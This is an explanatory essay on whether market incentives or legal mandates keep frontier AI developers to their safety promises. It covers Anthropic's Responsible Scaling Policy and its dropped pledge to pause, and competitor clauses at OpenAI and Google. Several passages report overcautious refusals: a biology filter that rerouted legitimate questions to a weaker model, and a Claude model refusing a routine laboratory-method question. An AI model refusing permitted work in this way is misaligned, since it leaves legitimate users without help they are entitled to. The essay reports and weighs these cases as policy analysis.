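# Market incentives and mandatory requirements for AI safety

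## When does a company keep a safety promise that costs it money?

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often called frontier developers, publish promises about safety. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others have policies that name the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, which a company may change or drop without breaking the law. Buildings, aircraft and medicines, by contrast, come under mandated requirements, where the law sets a safety duty and a firm that fails to meet it pays a penalty or does not get permission to sell.

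People who favour the voluntary route hope for a race to the top, in which one firm's safety practices lead rivals to match them because staff, customers and the public reward careful firms. Sceptics expect companies to drop their voluntary promises once keeping them becomes expensive. The two sides disagree about how long a company will keep a safety property (a feature of a product, or of how the firm makes it, that lowers the chance or size of harm) when keeping it costs money. Economists have studied that question for decades, mostly for cars and chemicals, and a few of their ideas apply directly to AI.

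### Safety that buyers feel and safety that protects others

Some safety properties benefit the customer who pays for them. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website does not want it to insult clients or leak their records. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a business on meeting this demand. A manager at the software company Salesforce said that its customers in finance and health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. "Businesses value trust and reliability," said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By the summer of 2025 the company reported $3.1 billion in revenue from selling programmers access to its models, against $2.9 billion for OpenAI. It is hard to say how much of Anthropic's revenue came from safety, since Kahn also reports that Claude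 won business customers largely by doing better at tasks such as coding.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) formally models the mechanism. Firms that build products on another company's AI model bear costs when it misbehaves, so they will pay more for access to a safer one. The supplier invests in safety to collect the higher fee, and competition among its customers generally increases that investment.

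Consumers also pay for protections they notice. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) offered people a series of choices between hypothetical subscription plans. Respondents valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, and at $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. They valued keeping their data out of model training at only $2.97, although policy debate has concentrated on this second protection.

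A filter that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon protects people who may never have used the model. Paying customers get no more protection than anyone else, and they have to put up with the filter's mistakes. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rerouted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users and accepted it because misuse could be catastrophic. An update in August cut rerouting by about 85 percent, though requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

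Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes queries between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. A small test in bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) shows how easily they can switch. Two researchers asked several models about a laboratory method that uses the detergent saponin to strip human cells from clinical samples. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, all answered. A molecular biologist scored the best two answers at 85 percent, one of which cost five cents. The test covered only one question.

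### External harm

Economists call damage an external harm when it falls on people who are neither seller nor buyer, so the price does not reflect it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which all three wrote while working at OpenAI, illustrates this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. The driver has a reason to pay for good brakes, but a pedestrian the car might hit has at least as much at stake and no part in the sale. In an AI example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), someone uses a model to make sexual images of a person without consent, and the victim suffers harm that never appears in the developer's accounts.

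The people at risk are therefore often not the people who can prevent the harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found vulnerability to AI risks spread across users, bystanders and nearly every sector of the economy. It notes that aviation, medicines and nuclear power have the same problem and address it through mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, with support from a public that expects low risk.

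The two sorts of safety overlap in practice. A bank that cares only about its reputation still has some reason to pay for a filter against weapons questions, because it does not want news reports that its chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent. But what it would pay reflects only its own embarrassment, which may be a small part of the harm.

### Goods whose quality buyers cannot judge

A buyer who is willing to pay for safety still has to be able to recognise it. Shoppers can judge a coat before they buy it and a restaurant after they have eaten there, but they cannot judge the quality of what economists call credence goods even after using them. A misuse filter is a credence good because a customer whose systems have not been attacked cannot tell whether the filter would have worked. Askell and colleagues compare complex AI models to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect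 either, and warn against waiting for failures to reveal quality when a failure could be irreversible.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can prevent trade. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers see only the price. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars of quality 1 or less. Their average quality is 0.5, so the average car is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. Lowering the price does not help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them and the average falls again. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer. No cars are sold, although both sides would gain from trading and would do so if everyone could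 see the quality.

In AI, a developer that spends heavily on a safeguard cannot charge for it if customers cannot tell it from a rival's cheap imitation. The comparison is imperfect because Akerlof's sellers know the quality of what they sell, whereas AI developers often struggle to measure the safety of their own systems, as Askell and colleagues note. A second objection is that good sellers have reason to prove their quality. If proof is free and reliable, the best seller discloses, then the next best, until buyers assume that any seller who discloses nothing has a poor product. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds that this process often stops halfway, because sellers publish the favorable results and withhold the rest.

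Their own experiment is moderately encouraging about disclosure. Over repeated rounds, participants could hand a decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Showing each system's accuracy score, without a score for the quality of its data, improved choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Even when shown both scores, people delegated only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. But participants bore the consequences of their own mistakes. A buyer who reads that a model is weak against weapons misuse has much less reason to act on it.

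Akerlof also listed institutions that arise when buyers can't judge quality. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, and licensing certifies a minimum level of competence. A brand lets customers retaliate against poor quality by buying elsewhere, but only if they find out that the quality was poor.

### The commitment problem

A promise about future conduct is also weak because the company can benefit from it before paying for it. A company can publish a pledge while the safeguard is cheap, and the pledge may bring in recruits, customers and goodwill straight away. By the time the safeguard becomes expensive, the company already has much of the benefit, and it decides again, with new competitors and perhaps new managers, whether to keep the pledge. Outsiders who foresee this will discount the pledge from the start, which hurts a company that intends to keep it. Economists call this the commitment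 problem. For example, Anthropic pledged in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind, then dropped the pledge in 2026.

In the villages Akerlof describes, people lend only when they can easily enforce the contract or know the borrower's character. The public can rarely enforce an AI company's safety policy or know the company's character.

Competition also makes safety promises harder to keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who delay a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious ones. Researchers use formal models of competition to work out how large this effect is. In Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (2026), Amodei said that the company's safety work makes commercial pressure harder to bear.

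### A condition for keeping a safeguard

One inequality puts these ideas together. A company that looks only at its profits keeps a safeguard while

*b* + *pF* ≥ *c*

where *c* is what the safeguard costs, including delay and lost customers; *b* is what the market pays for it, through sales, recruitment or reputation; *p* is the chance that someone catches a breach; and *F* is the penalty that follows. A purely voluntary commitment, with no legal consequence for dropping it, has a *pF* of zero.

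Suppose a safeguard brings a company a benefit *b* of $7 million a year at a cost *c* of $5 million. The company keeps it without outside pressure because it gains $2 million a year. If a rival then releases a faster model without the safeguard and *c* rises to $12 million, a profit-seeking company drops the safeguard, since doing so saves $12 million and loses $7 million. If the safeguard also spared outsiders $40 million in harm, its total benefit was $47 million, still well above its cost, but the company doesn't count the $40 million. To keep the safeguard in place, the expected penalty for dropping it, *pF*, has to be at least $5 million. A $50 million penalty with a one-in-ten chance of detection is just enough. With a one-in-twenty chance, the expected penalty is only $2.5 million, so the company still drops the safeguard.

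Liability is one way to bring the missing 40 into the company's calculation. A one-in-eight chance that a court would make the company pay for the whole harm would be enough. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice when developers, application builders and users all contributed to it. A large enough disaster would also exceed what any company or insurer could pay, so the threat of damages is weaker for the worst harms.

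The cost of a safeguard can also fall. Anthropic reports that an early version of its misuse filters added 23.7 percent to the computing cost of running a model and raised refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percent. The next version added about 1 percent to the computing cost. With reductions like this, a company may keep a safeguard it would otherwise have dropped because customers wouldn't pay for it and regulators didn't require it.

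Companies sometimes resist the pressure this condition describes. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-driven firm as an implausible worst case, since founders and employees care about what their products do. They add that assuming the worst of companies can help bring it about. A firm that keeps a safeguard when *b* + *pF* is less than *c* is acting on some motive outside the formula, and only companies' track records can show how long such a motive lasts.

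### Four questions

The terms of the condition are rarely available as numbers. Four plainer questions get at them, and they apply to a fire-rated wall as well as to an AI model:

- **Who pays?** The answer gives *c*, and shows whether the people who bear the cost also get the benefit.
- **Who can see a breach?** If only the company can, *p* is close to zero whatever the penalty.
- **Who can change the rule?** A company that may rewrite its own promise never has to break it.
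- **What follows a breach?** This is *F*: a fine, a lawsuit, a refused permit, or some bad press.

Fable 5's biology filter shows why the second question matters. Users notice and complain when it refuses harmless requests, but they don't learn that it allowed a dangerous one unless serious harm follows. Market feedback therefore pushes mostly towards a looser filter, and Anthropic itself decides what the filter blocks. The August update may well have been a plain improvement, since Anthropic says it retrained the filter to separate harmless questions from risky ones more accurately, but customers cannot check this.

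### The case for and against mandates

The main argument for a legal requirement is that it binds everyone. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from being first to market, do not race each other to the bottom on safety. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the minimum standard to a level most people accept. With a safety floor, meaning a minimum that every seller must meet, a careful company no longer loses business to rivals that lawfully skip the safeguard. Each firm is still tempted to cheat, so a floor may have little effect without inspection.

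Opponents of mandatory rules also have serious arguments. A rule has to be based on something measurable, and that may be the wrong thing to measure. Some AI rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers can now make a model more capable by using more computing power when it runs, which such a threshold does not count. Major legislation also takes years, while AI abilities change from month to month.

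Another objection to rules is that they favour incumbents. A large company can spread the cost of compliance over more customers than a newcomer can. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". Kahn reports that Sacks meant Anthropic was talking up dangers to win support for rules it was best placed to meet. The accusation concerns motive, and a self-interested company can still be right about a danger. But the effect on competition is a real drawback of any rule that does not place a lighter burden on smaller firms.

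Askell and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to regulation, add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so countries may compete to attract them with lenient rules. They also warn that regulators who cannot assess a system's risk may be too strict or too lax, and that badly designed rules can increase the danger to the public.

Lack of information is just as much a problem for voluntary commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and no standardised external audits. Those frameworks also typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. A company, like a regulator, may set the wrong threshold, but the company can also change it later without anyone else's approval.

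## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment, in September 2023. Its main promise was that if Anthropic's models became dangerous faster than the company could build safeguards, it would stop training and releasing stronger ones until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since then, and in February 2026 it removed the unconditional promise to pause.

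### How the pledge worked

Anthropic wrote the policy as a series of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that called for stronger protection, the company had to have stricter safeguards ready. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Such a model would need better filters against misuse. Its weights, the numbers set during training, would also need better protection, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters.

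The company sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need those safeguards were several generations away.

Because these rules barred Anthropic from training or releasing a model without the matching safeguards, the company would have to pause if it couldn't build them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same.

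The pledge was also meant to give employees who wanted to launch a model a reason to finish its safeguards, since the model couldn't launch without them. Anthropic calls this a forcing function and counts it among the policy's successes.

### The race to the top

Anthropic made its pledge partly because it expected rivals to follow, although a promise that bound only Anthropic seemed to put it at a disadvantage. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete".

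In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) writes that he thinks this happens mostly through hiring. Many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. When one of them accepts an offer, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies "become much more interested" in it. Customers or the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works through many separate decisions. He also admits that a company influences its rivals more when it is ahead, but getting ahead speeds up the whole field.

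Outsiders can't check the hiring story, because Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them, but they can check the published policies. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies later built filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require such frameworks by law.

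Besides Anthropic's example, developers faced pressure from the British government, which asked the leading ones for their safety policies in the autumn of 2023, before its summit at Bletchley Park. Publishing a framework is also much easier than obeying one.

Better evidence that the policy changed behaviour comes from May 2025, when Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. To meet that standard, it had developed filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers. The company was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had usually appeared by the time the studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution and later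 judged the burden reasonable.

Anthropic had also delayed a release before the policy existed. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was.

### Looser rules before the first test

Anthropic had begun to loosen the policy's details well before it activated ASL-3. The original policy called for a full round of tests after every three months of improvements to a model. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. Anthropic also dropped a rule that it keep a sixfold margin between its current models and a threshold, arguing that the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to determine how large the margin should be. The same version added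 a threshold for models that can speed up AI research. It kept the main promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards.

In March 2025, version 2.1 split the research threshold into two levels. Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before the ASL-3 safeguards did, and narrowed the range of threats those safeguards had to withstand. Until then, the standard for protecting model weights had covered all insiders except highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from many people gaining access to an unfiltered model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats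 the filters) than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway.

That may well be right. But when a company decides that part of its own standard is unnecessary just before the standard takes effect, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company could have met it in time.

### Version 3.0

The larger change came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

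Anthropic replaced the old pledge with two new duties. It has to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for security, alignment (making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend), safeguards and policy. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic grades its own progress and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to reach it. It also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what its models can do, which safeguards are in place, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

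One provision applies when Anthropic decides to go ahead with a risky model and a major reason is that rivals' models already pose similar risks. The chief executive then cannot approve the Risk Report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors'.

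Outsiders therefore learn more under version 3.0 than they did before. What disappeared was the general duty to stop.

A narrower duty remains in an appendix on competitors. The commitments there bind Anthropic only if its rivals are in a certain position. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, which in this policy means those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
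|---|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge | Yes, until it does |
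| There is strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model and one competitor, with weak safeguards, is three months behind. The first clause does not apply because the competitor will soon have such a model, and the second does not apply because the competitor's safeguards are weak. The third never requires a delay. Anthropic may still choose to wait, but the appendix does not require it to.

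That is also the most likely situation. In his November essay, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom have the lead that the first clause requires, and the second clause no longer applies if even one rival is careless. Both clauses also require Anthropic to know a good deal about its competitors' safety. The company concedes that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement.

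### Reasons and replies

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, as the biology tests showed, so reaching one did not let the company make a convincing case to governments and rivals. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the US government cared more about competitiveness. Third, a single company probably could not meet the requirements at higher levels. On this point Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a research institute. The report's strictest security level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and RAND judged it "currently not possible".

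Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply. It openly admitted the problem instead, which does it some credit, since outsiders would have had trouble spotting the looser definitions.

The third reason is an odd one for dropping the pledge to pause, however, because the pledge covered the case where the company could not build the safeguards in time. If SL5 is impossible, the old policy was to stop until it became possible.

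All three reasons rest on the argument that stopping alone would do more harm than good. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models, and that one-sided commitments made little sense with competitors racing ahead. The company acknowledged in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before the pledge had forced it to stop.

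Outsiders had taken the promise as binding, partly because people at Anthropic presented it that way. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, published an essay that called such policies "pauses done right" and urged people who wanted a halt to AI development to support them. Those who took his advice had spent two years supporting a promise that Anthropic could withdraw. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger might grow in small steps, with no single moment that would set off an alarm.

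Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of such policies before he joined Anthropic, publicly defended the revision. Rough numbers that Roger Dearnaley later offered in the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrate the reasoning on Karnofsky's side. Suppose advanced AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first, and 60 percent if anyone else does. If stopping only hands the lead to someone else, it lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

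The weakness of this argument is that any company that thinks itself the safest can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The argument also assumes that a pause would change only which company is in front, whereas the race to the top was supposed to work because one company's example influences the others. Anthropic can consistently believe that rivals are more likely to follow its example on a filter than on a pause, since a filter costs them much less to copy. But that means the race to the top is least reliable for the most expensive safeguards.

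### From version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic made four smaller revisions between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 added that the company might pause even when the appendix did not require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. It had covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now covers models that can stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, with harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold requires less potential harm but arguably a more capable model.

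In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic reduced the number of staff who must receive the complete Risk Report. Previously, all employees with regular clearance were entitled to it. Now at least 200 people are, and the others get a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth. The change makes a breach somewhat harder to notice, because the policy relies on employees to raise concerns. The same version requires the company to disclose every cut it makes in the public report.

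The definition that mattered most, for automated AI research, changed twice. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 allows two ways to reach it. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress is running at double its earlier pace, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Progress must also look likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace is demanding. If models normally improved as much in a year as a ninefold increase in computing power would allow, they would now have to improve as much as an 81-fold increase would allow.

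In July Anthropic clarified that this definition excludes cases where AI tools speed up research enormously but other sources of progress decline, so the overall pace stays flat. The company reasoned that a flat trend is not a sign of the runaway acceleration the threshold is meant to detect. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The dispute with the Department of Defense

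In the same week that it dropped its pledge to pause, Anthropic refused to give up another safety rule, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline.

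As a result, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with every military contractor. Anthropic's executives told a court that the losses could reach billions of dollars. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. Anthropic sued, and the first rulings were mixed. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures while the case went on, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

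This is the clearest case of Anthropic keeping a safety rule despite serious consequences. In the condition for keeping a safeguard, *F* is the penalty for dropping it, but here the government punished the company for keeping one. Anthropic did gain some public support, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's free app chart that weekend.

Several differences may explain why Anthropic kept its limits on military use but not its pledge to pause. The military limits were short and specific, and dropping them would have meant visibly giving in to a named customer by a fixed date. Few people outside the field had read the scaling policy, which contained the pledge, and Anthropic could change it whenever it chose. Anthropic also believed that pausing alone would do no good, whereas refusing to let its own model run a weapon prevents that use of the model whatever OpenAI does.

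### The research threshold is met

The new policy faced its own test that autumn, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. American law requires companies selling shares to the public to tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue a company that misleads them. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October.

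*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the original filing with its two amendments. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. By 2 November it had added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned from a filing required by securities law that the company had met one of its own most serious safety thresholds.

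The finding was close and rested on forecasts. In its report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. In an August report, the company had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which read the unredacted version of the August report, calculated from the company's figures that the factor was 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

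The version of the policy in force in 2025 required at least ASL-4 security in response to a dramatic acceleration of AI research. This meant protecting model weights from theft by states. Anthropic never fully defined that standard, but it had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so it would have had to stop if the security was not ready.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead plans to fund ambitious security research, record all critical activity in its AI development, and use AI to search the records for signs of trouble. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically and try to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward scheme. The separate list for the industry as a whole includes security against state hackers, at roughly RAND's second-highest level, and controls strict enough to stop the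 company's own chief executive from misusing a model.

The threshold carries one firm duty. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk, an outside expert must review the full version and publish comments. But Anthropic based its November finding on a trend and had not named a model that crossed the threshold. It was therefore up to Anthropic to decide whether the duty applied yet. The same was true of the appendix's first clause, which covers a model the company "will imminently develop".

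The comparison with the old policy is inexact, because the definitions changed and nobody can know how Anthropic would have interpreted its earlier rules under pressure. It might have paused, or it might have read "dramatic acceleration" more strictly.

### The measures of November 2026

On 30 November, less than three weeks after the filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down anyway. His essay sets out separate measures with different scopes, though several press reports described a single six-week delay to the company's next model.

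The first concerns models that Anthropic had already built. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a statement that the company had "paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse filters were not good enough for them. The pause delayed some launches and has no fixed end date. It lasts until Anthropic itself judges that the filters have improved. The company also restricted, but did not ban, its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

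The second concerns a model that did not yet exist. Anthropic postponed its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay did not affect models already on sale.

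Anthropic also began a trial of a 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is a small version of a rule that Amodei wants Congress to adopt. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It also gave evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture access to its models similar to that of employees.

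It is hard to say how much delay these measures cause. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thought this estimate somewhat too low. By the same model, if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These figures are highly uncertain, but they suggest that the 14-day wait, the less publicised measure, may be the more important.

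Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay was a sacrifice. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would now use the time and computing power for later stages, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that, after such a public statement, an employee would probably reveal it if the delay were a sham. The evaluators inside the company make exposure a little more likely, though Anthropic invited them and no law requires it to keep them.

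No clause of the scaling policy obviously required these steps, and Amodei presented them as voluntary. After reading the share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in October, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic would welcome outside evaluators but would not slow down on its own. A month later it briefly did, which showed that it was still willing to pause even though its policy no longer required it to.

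### Safety as a selling point

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise could mean that shareholders value caution, because they fear a disaster or expect customers to pay for trust. It could equally reflect rumours of a research breakthrough that had spread over the weekend, or relief that the delay was short.

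Anthropic could also afford to wait. It had gone public 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion in what Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes as the largest initial public offering on record. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company had $131 billion in cash and was profitable. A company short of money, or six months behind its rivals, would face a much harder choice, which Anthropic has not yet had to make.

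The offering gives some evidence of how investors saw the old pledge. They bought record amounts of Anthropic's shares nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. They might have paid more if it had kept the promise, or less, because a company that may have to stop training is a riskier investment. Mowshowitz noted that, in its prospectus, Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If that willingness had strongly appealed to investors, the company would have had good reason to emphasise it.

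The strongest objections came from people who had cared about the pledge. By Nolan's account, several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. These critics buy little of what Anthropic sells, but it would like to hire some of them. If Amodei is right that recruits drive the race to the top, Anthropic has more reason to fear losing their trust than any other market penalty.

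## OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI: rules conditional on rivals, and halts made without a law

OpenAI tied its safety rules to its rivals' conduct before Anthropic did. It added such a clause to its policy in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. In the summer and autumn of 2026, however, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its best models and then shelved one it was about to release, without an order from any regulator.

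### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could cause severe harm, which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI promises not to release it without adequate safeguards. A model that reaches the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, that could be a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified strict enough safeguards.

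The clause on rivals concerns marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly admit the change. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

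In its blog post about the new framework, OpenAI summarized the main point as "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew immediate criticism. But the clause is reasonable in one respect: if anyone can download an unfiltered model that helps build a weapon, OpenAI's filter stops few attackers, while its customers still have requests refused.

"More protective than the other developer" is a relative standard. Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, and a careless rival releases an equally able model that blocks 40%. OpenAI could lower its own rate to 41% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the test of overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI applies that test itself.

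The duty to announce a change is the condition most useful to outsiders, because it would expose the company to criticism. Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions through the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that advises the company's leaders on whether a model's safeguards are good enough to release it. The group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the framework does not require a separate announcement when a rival's model changes the decision.

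OpenAI's clause is still stricter than the appendix on competitors in Anthropic's current policy, because it keeps OpenAI's full safeguards in force when nobody knows how careful rivals are. In that situation, Anthropic's duties to delay do not apply, since they require evidence that its rivals are behind or are themselves careful.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion than OpenAI did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards are much less valuable to society if only one company applies them.

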